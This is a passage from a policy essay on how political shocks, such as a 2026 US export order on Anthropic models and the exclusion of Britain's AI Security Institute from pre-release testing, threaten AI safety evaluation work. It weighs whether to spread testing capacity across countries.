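Open-weight models are a partial way around this. Anyone can download them, and a downloaded copy is hard to take back, so a research group can keep one much as ICARDA kept duplicate seeds in the Arctic. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its new V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. That is close enough for a great deal of research on how models work and misbehave, but studying V4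 doesn't reveal what Anthropic or OpenAI is doing with its unreleased models.

### The export order of June 2026

Even a willing company needs legal permission to share a model. The June order required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards against certain cybersecurity uses. Anthropic considered the problem narrow, but it responded to the order by shutting off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

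The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States. A German physicist who reached America in the 1930s could work there, but a British AI researcher who moved to San Francisco would still have been barred from these models.

The EU was offered access to Mythos in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Information Age reported that when the government lifted the controls on June 30, Australia regained access to Fable but not, at first, to Mythos, which only certain American organizations could use. This shock was very short compared with the McMahon Act, which restricted Britain's access to American nuclear research for twelve years. But a single letter from the commerce secretary was enough to impose it, whereas the McMahon Act had to pass Congress.

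Access remained uncertain after the controls ended. In September Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, although similar American organizations got the model. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out and that it had not explained why. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported a second refusal by Anthropic and said OpenAI might also hold back a model. But OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, and on December 1 the institute published tests of that model and its successor.

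### Speed, private employers and secrecy

AI safety research has less that took decades to build than most of the sciences that earlier shocks damaged. About four in five technical organizations in the 2025 count started in 2020 or later. But its work goes out of date quickly. Anthropic released versions of Mythos in April, June and September 2026, so a group that stopped work for six months could find that its tests were too easy for the newest models.

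Many AI safety researchers work for private companies. A government could not use a civil service law to dismiss them, as Germany did with professors in 1933, but it could restrict what they work on or share. Companies can also hire displaced researchers faster than universities. Those researchers may then continue the same work, but they are no longer independent of the companies whose models they study.

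Few institutions can host the most sensitive AI safety work. More than 140 German institutions have hosted scholars under the Philipp Schwartz Initiative, but METR's risk assessment in early 2026 covered the internal models of four American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). If Anthropic turns an evaluator away, no other institution can offer access to its unreleased models, whereas a historian turned away by one university could apply to another.

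Secrecy makes it harder to pass on what evaluators learn. METR (2026) limits its most sensitive information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by codename. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it means that colleagues may be unable to take over if those researchers leave. Bell's engineers could cable Britain for an explanation when the magnetron did not match its drawings, but a former evaluator might be forbidden to answer a similar question.

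### The argument for spreading research across countries

Because of these problems, some people argue for more capacity outside the United States. Chatham House wants regional groups and "middle powers" to cooperate more, partly because American policy is unpredictable. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

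This plan makes sense as protection against political shocks only if a shock is reasonably likely and would mainly hit one country, and if researchers elsewhere could get the same inputs and take over in time.

**Another interruption like the June order seems quite likely**, though that doesn't make a purge of AI safety researchers likely. The historical cases can't be used to estimate a reliable probability, because people write far more about the purges that happened than about the ones that didn't. Threats often have little effect, as when Congress rejected most of the first Trump administration's proposed cuts to climate research. But the June order did not need Congress's approval, and it took effect at once.

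**The shock would hit only one country.** This was true enough in 1933 that Britain and the United States could take in scholars dismissed in Germany. It would also be largely true of a budget cut today, since the US government can't cut the British institute's funding. But the June order, an American decision, removed Anthropic's best models from researchers everywhere. Spreading researchers across countries does little to protect them from a shock in the country that has the models.

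**Researchers elsewhere could use the same inputs.** Sharing inputs failed badly at the Montreal Laboratory, even between wartime allies, and it is still a problem, as the British institute's exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1 shows. It can work when companies and governments cooperate. The American and British testing institutes each ran their own tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Researchers abroad can also use open-weight models without anyone's continuing consent. The condition therefore holds for much of AI safety research but not for testing unreleased American models.

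**They could take over in time.** California took almost six years to put its own greenhouse gas satellite into orbit. New versions of Mythos arrive every two or three months, so an institute that a government founded after a shock would miss several before it had hired its staff. A foreign institute could take over only if it already did similar work and had access.

The case for keeping trained people, methods and open-weight research in several countries is therefore much stronger than the case for duplicating the work evaluators do inside companies. An export order could stop a foreign institute's access to an American model even if the company had promised that access in a contract.

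### The cost of splitting a small field

There are also good reasons to keep the field in one place. If Apollo is right that evaluators need to work inside the companies, many of them have to be near those companies. Gyges argues that METR is already too thinly staffed to be a real check on Anthropic. METR's website lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders, so the team of six at Anthropic is equivalent to almost a quarter of them. METR also has a separate agreement with OpenAI. A second office abroad would need some of the same people.

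Gyges also objects that METR is too close to the companies, since it shares a research center with some of their staff. This is a reason to have evaluators elsewhere even if there is never a political shock. But RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that AI companies mostly decide who gets access to their models, so a more distant evaluator might be more independent but have less access.

Among those who stayed, the German dismissals did more harm to doctoral students than to established scientists. Similarly, experienced AI safety researchers might work well in a small foreign office, while newcomers would have fewer people to learn from. The field has many newcomers because it is growing by a fifth each year.

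Whether the protection is worth this cost depends on how much of the work it would save. Spreading the field is worthwhile if

p · r · L > c

where p is the yearly chance of a shock, L is the output the field would lose in that shock, r is the share of that loss that capacity abroad would prevent, and c is the output it gives up each year by being spread out. L and c are in years of the whole field's output. Suppose that a shock would halve output for two years, so L is 1, and that being spread out costs 5% of output. If capacity abroad would prevent half of the loss, a 10% yearly chance of a shock is enough to break even. If it would prevent only a tenth, because the models are out of reach, the chance has to be 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show that access to inputs matters as much as the likelihood of a shock. The formula also treats every year's research as equally valuable,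 which may be wrong if a few months of testing come just before a dangerous model's release.

### If a government closed a testing institute

Suppose a government ends its support for a testing institute of 100 people, and no other country restricts access to models. AI companies would probably be the first to offer the staff jobs. A foreign institute might offer some too, but about three-quarters of the American agricultural researchers and grant staff whom the US government ordered to move to Kansas City left their jobs instead, and that move was within the country. If the testers responded similarly, about 25 would move abroad.

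A new nonprofit in the same city could probably keep more of them, perhaps 50, if it had the money. At an assumed $300,000 per person a year, including computing, they would cost $15 million a year. The $71 million that METR raised in six months would cover almost five years. Soros's foundation began paying Soviet scientists four months after its announcement, so a determined donor could have the group working again well within six months. Testers with other offers might take them before then.

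Any test software the institute had already published would be available immediately. The government could keep the rest, especially tests involving dangerous biological or cyber knowledge. Confidentiality agreements would probably cover the records of earlier tests on unreleased models, and the agreements would not lapse just because the institute had closed.

Model access would be the hardest part to restore, because the companies had granted it to the institute and not to its staff. OpenAI took about nine weeks to go from Altman's promise to signed agreements, even though it already knew the organizations involved. A new nonprofit would first have to hire people and set up secure systems.

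| | First month | After six months, with a donor | After six months, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | All 100 looking for work | About 50 together in a nonprofit | Mostly at AI companies or scattered |
| Test software | Published tools available, the rest held by the government | Published tools updated and some others rebuilt | Published tools going out of date |
| Records of earlier confidential tests | Closed to former staff | Still closed | Still closed |
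| Unreleased models | Access ends | Perhaps a first short pilot | No access |

At the pace of Anthropic's 2026 releases, two or three new versions of Mythos could come out in those six months without the group testing them first. A donor could therefore save much of the team and still leave a gap in testing.

A partner institute abroad would shorten that gap if it were already testing the same models, as the British and American institutes did in 2024. It would have its own software, staff and agreements with the companies, so the 25 people willing to move could help expand work already under way. But if the partner were the British institute, Anthropic might still not send it the next model.
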